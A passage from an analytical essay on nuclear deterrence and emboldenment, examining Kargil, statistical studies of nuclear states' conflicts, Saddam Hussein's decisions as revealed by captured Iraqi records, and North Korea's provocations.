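Formal models support both versions. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) presents a model in which conventional war becomes much less likely when the two sides have reason to strike first with nuclear weapons, as the original paradox implies. *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith 2021) uses Robert Powell's model as a guide. That model adds the balance of conventional forces, and in it a nuclear risk can embolden a challenger who is weaker but cares more about the dispute. Powell put Pakistan in that category, as well as North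 Korea in a confrontation with the United States.

### Kargil, 1999

India and Pakistan both claim Kashmir, and the Line of Control divides it between them. Both countries tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Early in 1999 about 1,500 Pakistani soldiers crossed the line near Kargil, high in the Himalayas, while their government claimed they were irregular fighters. They occupied a strip 8 to 12 kilometres deep along a 150-kilometre front and threatened the main road supplying Indian forces in the far north.

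Kapur argues that nuclear weapons made Pakistan's support for Kashmiri insurgents look safe. Benazir Bhutto, a former prime minister of Pakistan, told him in 2004 that senior army officers had believed India "could not resort to conventional war" over that support. Jalil Jilani, a senior foreign ministry official, said that a conventional conflict could always "get out of hand", and that recognising this risk had deterred India and given other countries a stake in peace.

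Bailo and Goldsmith object that Bhutto was out of power during the Kargil war, and that believing a bomb deters an enemy is different from being emboldened by having one. She did connect the two in her interview with Kapur, but only for the insurgency, and she said only that Pakistan's nuclear capability "may have led" to it.

In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan*, Negeen Pegahi of the US Naval War College denies that nuclear weapons influenced the plan at all. She writes that the four generals behind it hardly thought about them, and that Pakistan's arsenal was not yet operational. The generals expected India to find the peaks too hard to retake, especially once the monsoon came. One of the four, Pervez Musharraf, had wanted such an operation for years, but his superiors had always rejected it as too risky. He became head of the army in October 1998. His promotion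 explains the timing at least as well as the nuclear tests do, though the tests might also have made an old plan look less risky to those who had to approve it.

In 1999, India's government ordered its forces not to cross the Line of Control. In 1965, before either country had nuclear weapons, India had answered an attack in Kashmir by invading Pakistan elsewhere. Kapur attributes the change partly to fear of a nuclear response. Pegahi points out that some 30,000 Pakistanis had crossed in 1965, a far greater threat, and that India's aim in 1999 was only to expel the intruders. India's army chief, V.P. Malik, said that political leaders also wanted international support. *Conditional restraint*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that the army prepared a large offensive elsewhere during the difficult first weeks but was never ordered to launch it. India might therefore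 have widened the war if it had kept losing. Bailo and Goldsmith think the available evidence cannot settle the question.

The reasons Pakistan stopped are clearer. India increased its infantry around Kargil from fewer than 10 battalions to more than 50, retook a series of peaks and moved ships within reach of Karachi. Pakistan's leaders had expected foreign governments to intervene in their favour, but the United States pressed them to withdraw, and the fighting was over by the end of July. Pakistan had lost hundreds of soldiers and gained no territory, and the quarrel between its army and its civilian government contributed to Musharraf's coup that October. The bomb may have emboldened the generals, but they also badly misjudged how India and the United States would react.

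India has since become more willing to strike back. After Kargil, many Indian officials concluded that Pakistan was exaggerating the danger of nuclear war. In 2019 Indian aircraft bombed a target inside Pakistan after a suicide attack in Kashmir, and in May 2025 the two countries exchanged missile, drone and air strikes for four days. In *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, Sood (2026) considers all-out war unlikely but thinks terrorist attacks could again lead to retaliation and escalation.

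### Whether nuclear states fight more

Horowitz (2009), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict*, looked for emboldenment in a large set of militarised disputes, in which states threaten, display or use force. He used several statistical models to test whether it mattered how long a state had possessed nuclear weapons. New nuclear states were significantly more likely to respond with force to a challenge, and their opponents were more likely to respond with force to theirs. Both effects reversed as the years passed. These findings suggest that a new bomb is unlikely to bring calm or make a ruler's enemies give way at first.

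An earlier study found that two nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs of states, but more likely to have smaller conflicts. Bell and Miller (2015) re-examined the question in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, using methods they considered more appropriate. They found that such pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars, and neither more nor less likely to have smaller conflicts.

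The original figure was never plausible, because there are so few cases. Bailo and Goldsmith's data for 1954 to 2010 count each pair of states once a year, and only 1,115 of the 566,221 observations involve two nuclear powers. Even if those pairs had fought no wars at all, the data could not rule out a rate of one war in every 370 observations. It is also unclear whether Kargil counts as a war, since researchers usually require at least 1,000 battle deaths. Kapur puts the toll above that, while Pegahi puts it at about 700.

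Bell and Miller also found more low-level conflict, but not more war, when only one state in a pair had nuclear weapons. They attributed this to nuclear states acquiring wider interests, rather than to their attacking because their weapons protected them from retaliation. Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, reanalysed their data and found that the result depended heavily on how Bell and Miller had pooled the pairs of states and on their including every pair in the world, however unlikely to fight.

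Bailo and Goldsmith estimated how much conflict three pairs of nuclear rivals would have had if the second country in each pair had not acquired the bomb. For each estimate, they combined other pairs of states with a similar history of conflict into an artificial pair that had not become jointly nuclear. This was meant to avoid comparing nuclear rivals with countries that have no reason to fight. India and Pakistan had more conflict after 1990 than estimated. China and India did not, and neither did North Korea and the United States, but the data ended in 2010, only four years after North Korea's first test.

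These studies mostly count direct clashes, so they can miss a state that fights through proxies. In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) added a measure of indirect conflict and found such conflict significantly more likely between two nuclear-armed states. This is some of the best statistical support for emboldenment, but it concerns pairs in which both sides have nuclear weapons, which excludes cases like Iran, which armed Hezbollah without having them.

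### Whether nuclear threats work

*Standoffs*, a chapter of Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann's 2017 book, analyses 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded a change and threatened force. It counts a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20 percent of the time and others 32 percent, but the difference was not significant after adjusting for the military balance, the stakes and other factors. Nuclear states also did not take noticeably more risks. They made a show of force in 78 percent of cases, compared with 74 percent for other states. American nuclear weapons did not compel North Korea to release the crew of the spy ship *Pueblo* in 1968, or Iran to free its American hostages in 1979.

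Matthew Kroenig studied a different collection of crises and reached the opposite conclusion, that the state with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win. He defended this finding on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that about 85 percent of those crises contain no coercive threat. They add that studies using the collection count the 1991 Gulf War as an American success, although the ultimatum to Iraq failed and the coalition had to fight.

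Success rates can also mislead because states choose what to demand. A post on Duck of Minerva gives a hypothetical example in which strong states demand 90 percent of whatever is in dispute, weak states demand 30 percent, and targets accept half the time in both cases. The success rates are identical, but the strong states get three times as much. Sechser and Fuhrmann checked for a related problem and found that 51 percent of nuclear states' demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72 percent of other states' demands. Nuclear states are therefore less likely to have failed because they chose harder disputes, but the finding does not show how much they asked for within each dispute. Downes and Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, argue that both sides of the debate have neglected such choices, and that a nuclear advantage should matter most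 when a threat surprises the target.

Pollack's argument could still hold even if Sechser and Fuhrmann are right. None of the nuclear powers in their data was on the usual American lists of rogue states. Pollack also expected Saddam to take territory with his army and rely on nuclear weapons to deter the United States from taking it back, and Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that nuclear weapons can deter.

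### Invasion or firmer deterrence

Pollack and Payne had similar doubts but recommended different policies. In *The Threatening Storm*, Pollack (2002) compared stronger containment, formal deterrence, covert action, air power in support of the Iraqi opposition, and invasion, and chose invasion. He saw the choice as "war now or war later", and thought the later war would be nuclear. He thought overwhelming force and the support of key allies could minimize the risks.

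This argument held only if Saddam was working towards a bomb, and he had no active nuclear programme. It also depended on Washington judging the consequences of a war in a distant country better than Saddam had judged those of his own wars. American troops spent more than eight years in Iraq, most of that time fighting insurgents whom the war's planners had not expected. If governments are bad at reading their enemies, that is a reason to distrust both deterrence and forecasts of an easy invasion.

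Payne (2009), in *On Nuclear Deterrence and Assurance*, suggests that a leader who accepts great risks may ignore a threat of punishment but hold back if he sees no workable way to succeed. Payne wants to "tailor" deterrence by finding out what a particular leader values and keeping forces that can threaten it. He thinks this requires the United States to have a larger and more varied arsenal than advocates of minimal nuclear forces would accept. He admits that nobody can show whether tailoring has worked. He also wants to prepare for the possibility that deterrence will fail, and accepts that against some opponents another strategy must come first.

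Deterrence by denial helps against both dangers that worry these writers. A leader who hears only good news may never take in a diplomatic warning, but he would find it harder to overlook an American division on the border he plans to cross. If he attacks anyway, the division can fight back. Local defences also reduce the protection an attacker gets from nuclear weapons, because the defender can defeat a small attack without invading the attacker's country, as India did at Kargil.

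Firmer deterrence becomes more dangerous when it looks like preparation for an invasion or comes with pressure that makes the leader's present position unbearable. The political scientist Victor Cha has argued that North Korea might then rationally use force, even with little hope of winning.

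## What Saddam Hussein's wars and captured records show

Pollack, Mearsheimer and Walt argued about Saddam Hussein in 2002 without access to his files. The following year, American forces captured millions of Iraqi state records, including recordings Saddam had made of meetings with his closest advisers. Iraq is therefore the only case in this dispute where historians can compare a supposedly undeterrable ruler's actions with what he said in private.

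The records have serious limits. Avey (2019), in *Iraq versus the United States*, notes that officials often wrote and said what they thought Saddam wanted to hear, although he also found real debate in the Revolutionary Command Council, Iraq's ruling body. Saddam liked to boast to foreign visitors, and many Iraqi officials gave interviews later, when they had reputations to protect. Chardell (2023), in *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered*, warns that the English translations are poor and mostly come without the Arabic originals. The Washington research centre that held the records closed in 2015. The worst gap concerns weapons of mass destruction. According to Golov (2013), in *Deterrence in the Gulf War*, Saddam ordered his staff not to document his secret weapons projects and appointed a committee to erase existing documents.

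### The attack on Iran, 1980

Saddam invaded Iran on 22 September 1980. Iran had about three times Iraq's population, and five years earlier the shah had made him give up half of the Shatt al-Arab, the waterway on their southern border. Pollack counted the invasion among Saddam's reckless gambles. Mearsheimer and Walt called it "an opportunistic response to a significant threat". Iran's new leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, wanted to spread his revolution, and by late 1979 his government was urging Iraq's Kurds and Shiites to revolt while its agents tried to kill senior Iraqi officials. The revolution had also temporarily disrupted Iran's army. On this reading, Saddam tried to seize a slice of border territory while he had the chance.

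*Deterrence and Saddam Hussein* (Schneider 2009), a US Air Force study, suggests that Saddam feared Iran would attack in a year or so, once it was better organised. The study also cites a RAND count of 76 conflicts between 1816 and 1974, of which the weaker side started 17. Attacking a stronger country is therefore unusual, but not rare enough to prove that a ruler is mad.

In *Deterrence Lessons From Iraq* (2012), the historian Amatzia Baram used the captured records to trace Saddam's reasoning. Days before the invasion, Saddam told his advisers that he had yielded to the shah in 1975 because the Soviet Union had refused him more ammunition and his army had only enough artillery shells for one more day. He could evidently back down when it was that clear he could not keep fighting. In the summer of 1979, his lieutenants warned him not to let Iran drag him into a war, and he agreed.

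By 16 September 1980 Saddam had changed his mind. He told his inner circle that Iran would let him take back the waterway because it would lose a war badly if it refused. When his cousin Ali Hassan al-Majid doubted this, Saddam conceded that Khomeini might fight, but said the Iranians would have to "recognize the Iraqi victory". He declared victory after six days, but the war lasted eight years and caused more than a million casualties in total.

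Mearsheimer and Walt explain why Saddam wanted to attack Iran in 1980, but not why he thought Iran would give in. Pollack attributes this belief to frightened aides keeping bad news from him, but that is not quite right, because Majid raised the obvious objection and kept his job. Baram finds that although most advisers stayed quiet, one usually spoke up, and Saddam ignored him or found a reason why the adviser was wrong. A foreign government trying to deter Saddam would have had the same difficulty persuading him.

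### Kuwait and the "green light"

Iraq ended the war owing an estimated $80 billion. Its oil revenue in 1989 was $13.3 billion, about half the pre-war level, and debt payments took 22 percent of the government's budget. Kuwait would not write off Iraq's debts, and it was pumping more oil than it had agreed to, which kept the price down. On 2 August 1990 Saddam's Republican Guard invaded Kuwait and controlled the country within two days.

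Pollack considered this another gamble by a man who could not see the danger. Mearsheimer and Walt replied that deterrence had not failed over Kuwait, because "it was never tried", and that Saddam had good reason to expect little opposition. On 25 July the American ambassador, April Glaspie, had told him that the United States had "no opinion" on his border dispute with Kuwait, and the State Department had said that Washington had no special commitment to defend Kuwait. Mearsheimer and Walt concluded that the United States had in effect given him a green light, whether or not it meant to.

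The records contradict the claim that Saddam expected to get away with invading Kuwait, although nobody in Washington threatened to fight for it beforehand. Avey found no sign that Saddam or his advisers discussed the Glaspie meeting before they invaded. On the day of the meeting, Iraqi military intelligence reported that the United States had said it would help Kuwait against any serious threat. Saddam told Glaspie that the Americans could send planes and rockets and "hurt Iraq deeply". Tariq Aziz, his foreign minister, said in 1996 that it was "nonsense to think that the Americans would not attack us". Chardell adds that Glaspie's remark was a stock phrase, which she had used with an Iraqi official at least twice in the previous week. According to the American account of the meeting, she also told Saddam that the United States could never excuse settling disputes by anything other than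 peaceful means.

If Saddam expected the United States to attack and invaded anyway, he looks more reckless than Mearsheimer and Walt allowed. According to Baram, he was confident he could outlast any American response. "Yours is a society which cannot accept 10,000 dead in one battle," he told Glaspie. He remembered that American troops had left Lebanon after losing some marines, and he had little respect for air power. "Give me one instance when an airplane has settled any situation," he said five days after the invasion.

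He also thought that doing nothing might bring him down. In February 1990 he told a meeting of Arab leaders that Soviet decline would leave the United States dominant for about five years, until Japan and a united Europe caught up, and that Israel might use those years to start a war. In April he threatened to "make fire eat half of Israel" if it attacked Iraq. When Kuwait kept overproducing oil, he concluded that its royal family had joined an American and Israeli plot to weaken him. Chardell considers the fear genuine, though mistaken, as did many foreign officials at the time. Israeli military intelligence later told the British ambassador that Saddam "was not merely making it up".

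After the invasion, Taha Ramadan, one of Saddam's deputies, asked his colleagues how they would have kept the people's loyalty if they had waited two more years, when they could not provide a minimal standard of living in a rich country. Aziz later said the choice was to strike first "or gradually get eaten up". Both men had an interest in presenting aggression as self-defence, but Chardell found the same fears in private conversations and intelligence reports from the months before the invasion.

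A ruler who believes this places little value on the status quo, so deterring him requires punishment to look much more certain, as in the earlier worked example. A sterner warning from Glaspie might therefore have failed.

American troops in Kuwait might have been a better deterrent. Saddam kept the invasion so secret that his army's chief of staff learned of it only after it had begun. He told his subordinates that an earlier Iraqi ruler had pressed his claim to Kuwait too openly in 1961, which gave Britain time to send soldiers. Saddam feared that a foreign army would reach Kuwait before his own did, and deterrence by denial depends on that fear.

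Saddam's planning was otherwise careless. Until late July he leaned towards taking only two islands and a strip of land near the border. Chardell reports that Saddam then decided to take all of Kuwait because it would give him more leverage to deter the United States and Israel. But according to Baram, the party leadership heard of the larger plan four hours before the invasion, and when Aziz asked why, Saddam said, "Because it makes no difference."

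### The refusal to leave

The United Nations gave Iraq until 15 January 1991 to withdraw from Kuwait. Saddam kept his army there, though the United States had assembled a coalition of 34 countries and an army far better than his. Mearsheimer and Walt argued that his decision looks foolish mainly in hindsight. A hasty retreat would have damaged him at home, Congress was divided, and most Western military experts expected the Iraqi army to put up a strong defence. They saw no reason to expect Saddam to know how the war would go when Americans did not.

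The records support them on one point they did not make, that Saddam doubted leaving Kuwait would save him. He had suspected since the late 1970s that Washington wanted to overthrow him. In October he told Yevgeny Primakov, the Soviet envoy, that the American siege of Iraq would continue even if he withdrew, and the day before the deadline he told Yemeni officials, "We have no guarantees if we withdraw." *Sanctions with Inspectors* (Pauly 2025) calls this problem the assurance dilemma. Schelling had asked whether a threat needs to come with a promise of restraint, and in Saddam's case it evidently did.

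But Saddam also badly misjudged the odds of war, as Pollack said. In October 1990 Aziz told Saddam that the American government could not back down after announcing another 100,000 troops. Saddam put the chance of an attack at no more than 50-50. He dismissed generals who brought him pessimistic reports, and two days before the deadline he asked his officers whether the Americans could do anything if Iraq captured 20,000 of them. Kevin Woods, a retired American colonel who studied the records, told The Washington Institute (2010) that Saddam demanded raw information from his intelligence services and forbade them to interpret it. Woods thought Saddam was brilliant at managing rivals inside Iraq but incompetent abroad.

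A month of bombing changed Saddam's mind about staying in Kuwait. On 15 February Iraq offered to leave on certain conditions, and a week later Aziz agreed in Moscow to withdraw immediately and unconditionally. President George H. W. Bush demanded that Iraq finish withdrawing within 48 hours. By later estimates, Iraq would have had to abandon about half its tanks and artillery in Kuwait to meet that deadline. Saddam refused because he needed the army to hold Iraq together and keep himself in power. The coalition then attacked on the ground.

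Mearsheimer and Walt saw Saddam as correcting a mistake, which seems fair. On 23 February he told his lieutenants that it was better for them to pull the troops out than for the enemy to do it. But it took weeks of air strikes to convince him of what Aziz had told him in October. A ruler may survive such a delay in a conventional war, but he might not have time to correct his mistake in a nuclear crisis.

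### The weapons he held back

Iraq fired 43 missiles at Israeli cities during the war, none with a chemical or biological warhead. It had plenty of chemical and biological weapons but did not use them against the coalition either. Mearsheimer and Walt considered this good evidence that Saddam could be deterred. Aziz and Wafiq al-Samarrai, the head of military intelligence, both said afterwards that Iraq had held back because the Americans had hinted at nuclear retaliation. Dick Cheney, the secretary of defense during the war, recalled an Iraqi intelligence chief saying that the price would have been "too dear and too high".

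The dates do not quite fit this account. James Baker, the secretary of state, delivered the American warning on 9 January 1991, but Aziz had already cautioned his colleagues in November 1990 that using chemical weapons would give the Americans "an excuse for a nuclear attack". Avey concludes that the Iraqis had set this limit themselves, because they knew what weapons the United States had. Iraq took the danger seriously enough to have a government committee study what a 20-kiloton bomb would do to Baghdad, and to hold a large evacuation drill in one of the city's suburbs in December.

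The Americans were much less interested in using nuclear weapons than the Iraqis supposed. Saddam apparently feared a nuclear attack, but Bush ruled one out even in response to chemical weapons, according to his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft. The *Los Angeles Times* had reported in October that American military officials had no plans for a nuclear response to a chemical attack.

Golov instead concludes from the records that American and Israeli deterrence played only a minimal role. He argues that Saddam believed he could hit Israel with unconventional warheads and planned to do so under certain conditions, which never arose. There is good evidence for such a plan. In mid-January Saddam told his advisers that Iraq would use its "other warheads" only in return for similar warheads from the enemy. After the war, Iraqi officials told UN inspectors that the weapons were meant to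 be used in response to a nuclear attack on Baghdad.

At the Washington Institute's meeting, David Palkki, then deputy director of the centre that held the records, examined three common explanations for why Saddam did not use chemical weapons in the 1991 war, and found them insufficient even in combination. The threat of nuclear retaliation cannot fully explain his restraint, because he thought the Americans might use nuclear weapons whether or not he used chemical ones. The fear that the coalition would march on Baghdad had less effect than is often supposed, since he already believed Washington wanted to overthrow him. Technical trouble is an unlikely reason, because the head of his weapons programmes reported in January 1991 that the chemical and biological weapons were ready. Palkki still thought deterrence had succeeded, but for a mixture of reasons.

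The disagreement is partly about what counts as deterrence. If Saddam meant to use these weapons only after a nuclear attack, his enemies' threats were not needed to stop him from ordering their use in January. But that doesn't explain why he set the condition so high, and Aziz's remark in November suggests that fear of American nuclear weapons was part of the reason. Golov's argument therefore casts more doubt on whether Baker's warning deterred Saddam than on whether the American arsenal did.

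Saddam also handled the chemical weapons very differently from Kuwait's oil wells, although Baker's warning covered both. He let field commanders decide when to set fire to the wells. For the missiles, his instruction was to use conventional warheads first, and he gave a trusted bodyguard a code-word system, with its own radio and telephone network, in case he changed it. Some evidence suggests that he approved a chemical or biological launch in advance if the enemy struck Baghdad with nuclear weapons, but otherwise he seems to have kept the decision to himself. He evidently thought that using chemical weapons was far more dangerous than burning the wells.

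Baram takes the middle view that deterrence worked only in part. He argues that Saddam respected threats that did not interfere with his most important plans and explained away the rest. Smoke from the burning oil wells hampered coalition aircraft, and Saddam hoped terrorist attacks would turn the Western public against the war, so he convinced himself that Washington could not or would not punish him for either. This account is plausible but hard to test, because a historian can always say that any threat Saddam obeyed did not interfere with his most important plans.

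Historians may never settle the question, because the most useful documents would be the ones Saddam told his staff not to write or told his committee to erase. The coalition also stopped well short of Baghdad, so nobody found out what Saddam would have done with these weapons if he had been about to lose power.

### A bomb for a longer war

Saddam also had an offensive use for his chemical weapons. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb?* describes how he expected them to protect Iraq while it fired conventional missiles at Israel. He predicted that Israel would reply with conventional missiles because it would fear a chemical attack on its cities if it used nuclear weapons. He wanted Israel to reply because Arab governments might then have left the American coalition, but Israel held back under American pressure. His plan was a small example of the stability-instability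 paradox, with chemical weapons in place of nuclear ones.

He had once imagined the same thing on a much larger scale. Brands and Palkki (2011), in *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb*, found that in the late 1970s and early 1980s he wanted a nuclear weapon mainly so that he could fight a conventional war against Israel. In 1978 he told officers that Israel would answer an Arab attack by threatening to use its atomic bomb, and the Arabs would then have to decide whether to go on. "If they do not have the atom, they will stop," he said. With their own bomb, they could cancel out the Israeli threat and rely on their larger armies.

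In March 1979 Saddam told the Revolutionary Command Council that Iraq should ask the Soviet Union for a bomb. "We only want one weapon," he said. He had in mind a war lasting many months, in which Iraq and its allies would retake, metre by metre, the land Israel had captured in 1967 and "drown the enemy with rivers of blood".

This is the best direct evidence that a ruler on the American list hoped a nuclear bomb would let him start a war. Mearsheimer and Walt had written that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons mainly to stop the United States from overthrowing him. Brands and Palkki accept that he also wanted security, but conclude that his aims were mainly offensive and give "good cause for both pessimism and alarm".

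Yet the same remarks show that Saddam expected to obey a nuclear threat. Imagining an American ultimatum during a war with Israel, he said his answer would be, "Yes, thank you, we will stop." He was also careful while only Israel had the bomb. When Israeli aircraft destroyed his Osirak reactor in 1981, neither he nor any of his leading advisers proposed retaliating, though the war with Iran left them little to retaliate with. In 1989 his half-brother, who feared he was planning to attack Israel, warned him that the Israelis "can wipe us off the face of the earth". Saddam responded by promising to rebuild the nuclear programme.

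Saddam seems to have been deterrable while he had no nuclear weapon, and to have expected one to free him from Israeli threats. It is unclear whether it would have. He never worked out how to supply an army so far from Iraq, or why Israel would treat an invasion of the Golan Heights as a limited war. The Foreign Policy Research Institute essay points out that he also attacked Iran and Kuwait with little preparation, so the gaps in this plan are little reassurance that he would not have tried it. But he described the plan before eight years of war with Iran and the defeat in Kuwait, and there is no way to know whether he would have acted on it in the 1990s.

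### The retreat of 1994

After the Gulf War the United Nations kept its sanctions on Iraq, to be lifted only when inspectors could confirm that it had disarmed. In October 1994, with the economy in ruins and plots against him multiplying, Saddam began moving four divisions of the Republican Guard towards Kuwait, much as he had done in July 1990. The United States sent 30,000 troops and several hundred aircraft and said it would destroy his forces if they stayed. Saddam quickly withdrew them.

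The episode is evidence against the view that threats meant nothing to Saddam, and Mearsheimer and Walt counted it as a clear success for deterrence. The records contain little about his reasons. He told his lieutenants that "there were facts" that had forced him to pull back. Baram thinks Saddam remembered 1991 too well to explain away the danger, and notes that he could instead ease the sanctions by selling oil under UN supervision.

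It is less certain that the United States deterred an invasion, because Saddam may not have intended one. He told his lieutenants that he had only wanted to break the deadlock over sanctions, and Pauly also thinks Saddam staged the crisis to divide the countries that supported the sanctions. If so, the United States compelled him to end a bluff.

An article in Middle East Quarterly found this pattern throughout the period of containment and called Saddam "very compellable but not easily deterrable". Theorists usually expect deterrence to be easier than compellence. The article argues that Saddam was hard to deter because he lost so little by trying, since backing down merely returned him to where he had started. In the formula for the leader's gamble, the worst outcome is then the status quo instead of ruin, so almost any chance of a gain is worth taking. The United States could have made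 him lose more by trying, but only by punishing him after he had given way, which would have taught him that giving way did not help.

### The forecast of October 2002

American intelligence agencies judged in their October 2002 estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, that Saddam was for now "drawing a line short of" terrorist attacks on the United States, because being caught would give Washington a stronger case for war. They thought he would probably attempt secret attacks on American soil if he believed that an assault threatening his regime was imminent or unavoidable. If he became desperate enough, they thought, he might even help al-Qaeda carry out a chemical or biological attack as his last chance for revenge. The agencies said they had low confidence in their ability to predict when he would use such weapons.

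The CIA (2002) made part of a secret hearing public in a letter to the Senate on 7 October, sent in the name of its director, George Tenet. At the hearing, Senator Carl Levin had asked how likely Saddam was to start an attack with WMD if he did not feel threatened. A senior intelligence official answered that the likelihood was "low" for the foreseeable future. Levin then asked how likely Saddam was to use chemical or biological weapons if the United States attacked him first, and the official answered, "Pretty high, in my view."

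This embarrassed the White House because on the same day Bush gave his Cincinnati speech about the danger of waiting. The next day Tenet (2002), in *Statement by DCI George Tenet*, denied any inconsistency. He said the chances of an attack were low "at this moment", but that Saddam would become more likely to use WMD "for blackmail, deterrence, or otherwise" as his arsenal grew.

The agencies were badly wrong about the arsenal, believing that Saddam probably had between 100 and 500 tonnes of chemical agents. But their view of his behaviour did not depend on that figure, and that view fits what he did in 1991, when he kept his weapons for an emergency. Brands and Palkki's findings give some support to Tenet's warning about the future, at least if Saddam's growing arsenal had come to include a nuclear weapon.

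### The misreading of 2003

Saddam had no such weapons when the invasion came. He also did not expect the United States to overthrow him, and this misjudgement did him more harm than any other.

Woods and Stout's *Saddam's Perceptions and Misperceptions* (2010) traces Saddam's view of the United States to the way he remembered the Gulf War. He came to regard the war as a modest success, mainly because he was still in power when it ended, and he took some of the credit for Bush's defeat in the 1992 election. In 1991 his defence ministry could still write that the coalition's air forces had "vastly outweighed" Iraq's defences, but it estimated that Iraq had shot down between 44 and 150 aircraft. The coalition's initial count of its losses to enemy action was 38. In 1994 Saddam gave his commanders the memoirs of the American and British generals who had beaten them and told them to correct what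 he considered lies. Most officers learned to repeat the official version, and by 2002 Saddam was relying on it to judge American strength and determination.

In March 2002 a visitor who had just met American officials warned Saddam Hussein that the United States was preparing to move against him. Saddam replied that the Americans would probably not strike, or would hit only military targets, and that they would not try to change the regime for some time. He had forbidden his military intelligence service to analyse American intentions, which he considered a matter for politicians. According to Woods and Stout, he did not realise that his rule was ending until well after the invasion started in March 2003.

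Pollack had predicted this kind of error, and it counts against Mearsheimer and Walt's remark that Saddam's survival instincts must be "finely honed". But Saddam had also stopped believing that complying would keep him safe. According to Pauly, Saddam secretly destroyed his banned weapons after the Gulf War and admitted only to what he thought his enemies already knew, because he feared that further admissions would bring further punishment. In August 1991 he complained to his advisers that he had given up everything and received "not even a piece of bread" in exchange. In the later 1990s, and especially after 1998, the Clinton administration made it known that it wanted him gone and that sanctions would last as long as he stayed in power.

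At a meeting in 2002, most of Saddam's leading advisers told him that only full disclosure would prevent an American attack, but he refused. He said Iraq had lied to the inspectors so often that they would not believe the truth, and would take whatever he gave them and ask for more. Baram thinks he also wanted Iran and Iraq's Shiites to believe that he still had chemical weapons. Pauly finds no new evidence for that explanation and thinks Saddam did not want to reveal the extent of his past programmes to the Americans. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Cheater's Dilemma*, adds that lower officials feared angering him by disclosing things, even when they had permission.

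On 17 March 2003 Bush demanded that Saddam and his sons leave Iraq within 48 hours. Avey argues that refusing made sense by then. Saddam hoped that the Americans would only bomb him or occupy the south, so refusing gave him a small chance of staying in power, whereas leaving meant certainly losing it and probably dying.

In *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, the political scientist David Lake (2010) blames both Washington and Baghdad for the 2003 Iraq War. A common theory holds that wars break out because each side has information the other lacks, or because neither can trust the other's promises. Lake thinks neither explanation is enough for 2003. He argues that the important misunderstandings were ones each government had created for itself. Saddam could not send an accurate message to all his audiences at once, and the Bush administration was so sure he was uniquely evil that no promise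 from him could have satisfied it.

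## Whether North Korea's provocations are reckless or calculated

The files of North Korea's rulers remain closed, so historians cannot check what they said in private, as they have with Saddam. Outsiders must judge Kim Il Sung, his son Kim Jong Il and his grandson Kim Jong Un mostly by what their forces have done. CSIS's *Database North Korean Provocations* lists more than 460 incidents, including missile and nuclear tests, hijackings, bombings, exchanges of fire and incursions into South Korea. Yet in the seventy-three years since the Korean War ended, North Korea has not tried again to conquer the South.

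### How a deterred state can keep attacking

A threat of retaliation usually deters some acts and not others. In the first section's comparison, an attack looks worthwhile if *pG* is larger than *qC*, and a ruler can make that comparison separately for each attack. Suppose a bombing abroad is worth 10 to him and has an even chance of success, and he sees a 10 percent chance of a reprisal that he counts as a loss of 20. His expected gain is 5 and his expected loss is 2, so he orders the bombing. An invasion might be worth 100 to him, but he sees a 20 percent chance of success and an 80 percent chance of ruin, which he counts as a loss of 100. He expects to gain 20 and lose 80, so he shelves the invasion, even though his attitude to risk is the same in both cases.

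Reprisals for small attacks are unlikely because North Korea could do so much damage if the fighting spread. Central Seoul is about 50 kilometres from the border, and about half of South Koreans live in and around the city, in an area partly within range of North Korean artillery. A South Korean president who answered the death of a few soldiers by bombing the North would risk a war that could kill many thousands. Each side therefore deters the other from a large war, which leaves room for smaller attacks, a pattern known as the stability-instability paradox. North Korea had this protection decades before its first nuclear test in 2006.

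### The invasion of 1950

Kim Il Sung tried to conquer the South once, when the United States seemed unlikely to defend it. American combat troops had left in June 1949. On 12 January 1950 Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, described an American defence line in the Pacific that ran through Japan and the Philippines and left out South Korea. He made only a vague promise that countries beyond the line could look to the United Nations if their own resistance was not enough. A week later the House of Representatives narrowly rejected a bill to aid South Korea, though Congress passed another version in February.

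In 1949 Stalin turned down Kim Il Sung's requests to invade South Korea. In late January 1950 he told Kim he was ready to help, and when Kim visited Moscow that April, Stalin explained what had changed. The Communists had won the civil war in China, the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, and reports from the United States suggested that the Americans did not want to get involved. Stalin made his approval depend on Mao's and warned Kim that Soviet troops would not rescue him. Kim assured Stalin that he would win within three days.

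North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950. President Harry Truman sent American forces within a week, and by the autumn they and their allies had almost destroyed Kim Il Sung's state, which survived because China entered the war. More than two million people died, and the armistice of July 1953 left the border close to where it had been.

Historians doubt that Acheson's speech was decisive, since Stalin had several reasons for changing his mind. But Stalin and Kim went ahead because they expected the United States to stay out, which they would have had much less reason to expect if American soldiers had been stationed on the border. The United States signed a defence treaty with South Korea in October 1953 and has kept troops there ever since. The invasion therefore shows how North Korea acted when others made little effort to deter it.

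### From the Blue House to the landmines

The late 1960s were the most violent years after the armistice. On 21 January 1968, police stopped 31 North Korean commandos in South Korean uniforms a few hundred metres from the Blue House, the presidential residence in Seoul. The commandos had orders to kill President Park Chung-hee. Twenty-six South Koreans, four Americans and nearly all of the commandos died in the raid and the manhunt that followed.

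Two days later North Korean boats seized the *Pueblo*, an American intelligence ship, killing one sailor and taking 82 others prisoner. Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft carriers and hundreds of planes to the region, but he was already fighting in Vietnam and did not want a second war. He also sent an envoy, Cyrus Vance, to talk Park out of retaliating on his own. North Korea freed the crew after eleven months, when an American general signed an apology he had just disavowed aloud.

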